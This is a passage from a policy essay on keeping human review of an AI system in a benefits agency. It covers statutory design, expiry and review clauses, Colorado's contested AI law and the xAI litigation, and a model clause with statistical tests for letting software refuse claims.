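A procurement rule could require software that hides the AI's recommendation until an official has recorded her own view. A later minister could cancel the rule but might have to pay to change the software. A statute is stronger, although New York repealed the assessment and review duties it had restored within two months of restoring them. Indonesia's constitutional rule on education spending gave teachers a rule they could seek to enforce, even against a popular president's programme.

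In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue against freezing present arrangements when nobody knows how AI will change work. They oppose bans on automation and job guarantees, citing research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others that strict employment protection slows innovation. They would first improve measurement and run many small experiments. They write about the labour market, where companies compete and fail, so the evidence does not apply directly to public offices.

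Their warning about uncertainty does apply here. If a constitution required officials to decide every benefit claim without AI, the rule would cause 3,000 extra wrong decisions a year at the agency's illustrative error rates. That number would rise to 7,000 if the AI's error rate fell to 1%, and repealing the rule could take years.

A constitution should therefore contain only rules whose purpose does not depend on AI's accuracy, such as reserving public offices for natural persons. A statute can specify which decisions need review, and regulations can set details such as sample sizes.

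### Expiry dates and duties to review

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a limit and removes a harmful one even if nobody campaigns against it. It also removes a useful limit if legislators are too busy or deadlocked to renew it. A supplier that wants its software to make more decisions would only have to block the renewal.

A duty to review leaves the limit in force until legislators change it. This protects claimants better, but a government can ignore the review or treat it as a formality. The statute could require an independent body to publish the review and require the legislature to vote on the review's recommendations by a fixed date.

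The agency's statute could make the limit on the AI's authority permanent and any permission to exceed it temporary. If legislators did nothing, the AI would then lose authority instead of gaining it. A good reason to prefer this default is that an agency can restore review within weeks if it still has trained officials, but needs two years to train a replacement.

### Conditions for changing a limit

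A statute can also name the results that would justify loosening or tightening a limit. The agency and its supplier then know what they have to prove, and a minister will find it harder to loosen the limit simply to save money. But the agency may work towards the measured results and neglect everything else.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for some purposes, such as tracking the loss of human influence. For that, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's role in forming policy and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They don't say what level of any measure would mean that people were losing control. Until researchers know more, a practical condition is that officials can still do the work without AI.

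### Coordination between jurisdictions

Kulveit and colleagues consider international coordination essential because countries that adopt the same limit don't lose ground to one another by keeping it. Coordination matters most for weapons and for rules on AI companies, while a country can protect its benefit claimants on its own.

Coordination also has drawbacks. Negotiations are slow and may produce a weak rule, and if every government adopts the same rule, nobody can compare it with an alternative. A single amendment can also delay a shared law everywhere at once, as happened when the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties in every member state. Neighbouring governments could instead agree on common tests and records but set their own limits.

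### Colorado's law and the federal government

Colorado's attempt to regulate automated decisions shows how a limit can go unenforced without a court ruling against it. The state passed its first AI law in 2024, but legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up an AI litigation task force. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the department can challenge them in court. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that attempts to override state AI laws through Congress had so far failed.

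Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's algorithmic discrimination law. xAI argued that the law violated free speech by forcing the company to change its model's output, regulated business outside Colorado, used vague terms and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent discrimination but exempted measures to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

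On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from investigating or acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make its request.

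The Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the delay to Colorado's 2024 AI law (Colorado Politics, *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced that law with SB 26-189, a narrower act that includes a right to human review. The 2024 law was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

In early December 2026, the order still prevented enforcement, though the new act was due to take effect on 1 January. Colorado had adopted its rules on 19 November, so xAI's deadline would be 17 December if the 28 days ran from that date. Moore & Van Allen point out that xAI may never file. The order does not cover that possibility, so the parties might have to ask the court how long the order lasts.

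Companies will therefore have legal duties from January, but the attorney general, who alone can enforce them, cannot yet do so. Enforcement may be light even once he can, because his department has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw complains that this promise does not bind the department, and people seeking a review cannot rely on it either.

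If Colorado had fought the request to stop enforcement, a court might not have granted it. In September, a federal court in Minnesota refused xAI's request to block a different AI law, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Colorado had a reason to agree, since it was about to rewrite its law, but the agreement covered the new law too.

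Drafters can reduce these risks by putting the human review requirement in its own statute, so that a dispute over another provision does not suspend it. Claimants should also be able to enforce the requirement themselves, because a court order barring the attorney general from enforcing it would not necessarily stop them.

A state that limits only its own agencies may also face less federal opposition. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override "unduly burdensome" state AI laws but let states control their own use of AI, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). This recommendation does not bind Congress.

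### A review clause for the benefits agency

The agency's statute already requires an official to review every refusal. The clause below would let the AI refuse some claims alone, subject to appeal, if the evidence supported it. These might include claims in which the claimant declares an income above the legal limit.

> The legislature may let the software refuse a class of claims without prior review for up to two years at a time. Claimants may appeal to an official with power to change the result. The law must leave no discretion in that class, and an independent inspector must certify that the conditions for permission were met over the previous two years. Experts who decided 1,000 random proposed refusals again must have found no more than 10 wrong. Experts who checked 385 random refusals that officials had overturned must have agreed with the officials in fewer than 28% of cases. Reviewers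 must have had the time, evidence and training that the law requires. Officials must have been at least 90% accurate in annual tests without the software, and the agency must have successfully rehearsed a shutdown. The permission ends immediately, and review resumes, if experts find 10 or more wrong refusals in a random quarterly sample of 400, officials' accuracy without the software falls below 88%, the agency installs a version that has not passed the test on 1,000 proposed refusals, or any appeal waits more than 30 days for a decision. No test result permits the software to accuse anyone of fraud, decide a hardship exemption or change the eligibility criteria.

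The second test in part 2 measures whether review does more good than harm. If all errors were equally bad, more than half of the officials' changes would have to be right. If a wrong refusal does w times as much harm as a wrong grant, the share that are right only has to be greater than:

**1 ÷ (1 + w)**

If the legislature considers a wrong refusal twice as bad, the share must be above 33%. The clause uses 28% because a sample of 385 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

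Suppose the class contains 10,000 proposed refusals a year, and the AI gets 1% wrong. If officials catch 30% of those errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct refusals, they fix 30 errors and introduce 198. Only 13% of their changes are right, so the AI would pass this test.

An agency that wanted to end review could cheat by rushing its reviewers until their changes were mostly wrong. The inspector therefore has to certify that the reviewers had enough time and evidence.

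The quarterly sample makes a false alarm unlikely. If the AI's true error rate stays at 1%, the chance of finding 10 or more errors among 400 refusals is less than 1 in 100. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance is more than 99%.

Ending review for this class of claims would save 2,500 hours a year, or $100,000. Deciding the quarterly samples again to check whether the AI should keep its authority, at 45 minutes per claim, would cost $48,000, almost half of the saving.

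These samples would contain too few errors to show whether the AI treated one group of claimants worse than others. The inspector should take separate samples from groups that the AI might handle badly, such as people paid every four weeks, and should be able to end the permission for any group with a high rate of wrong refusals.
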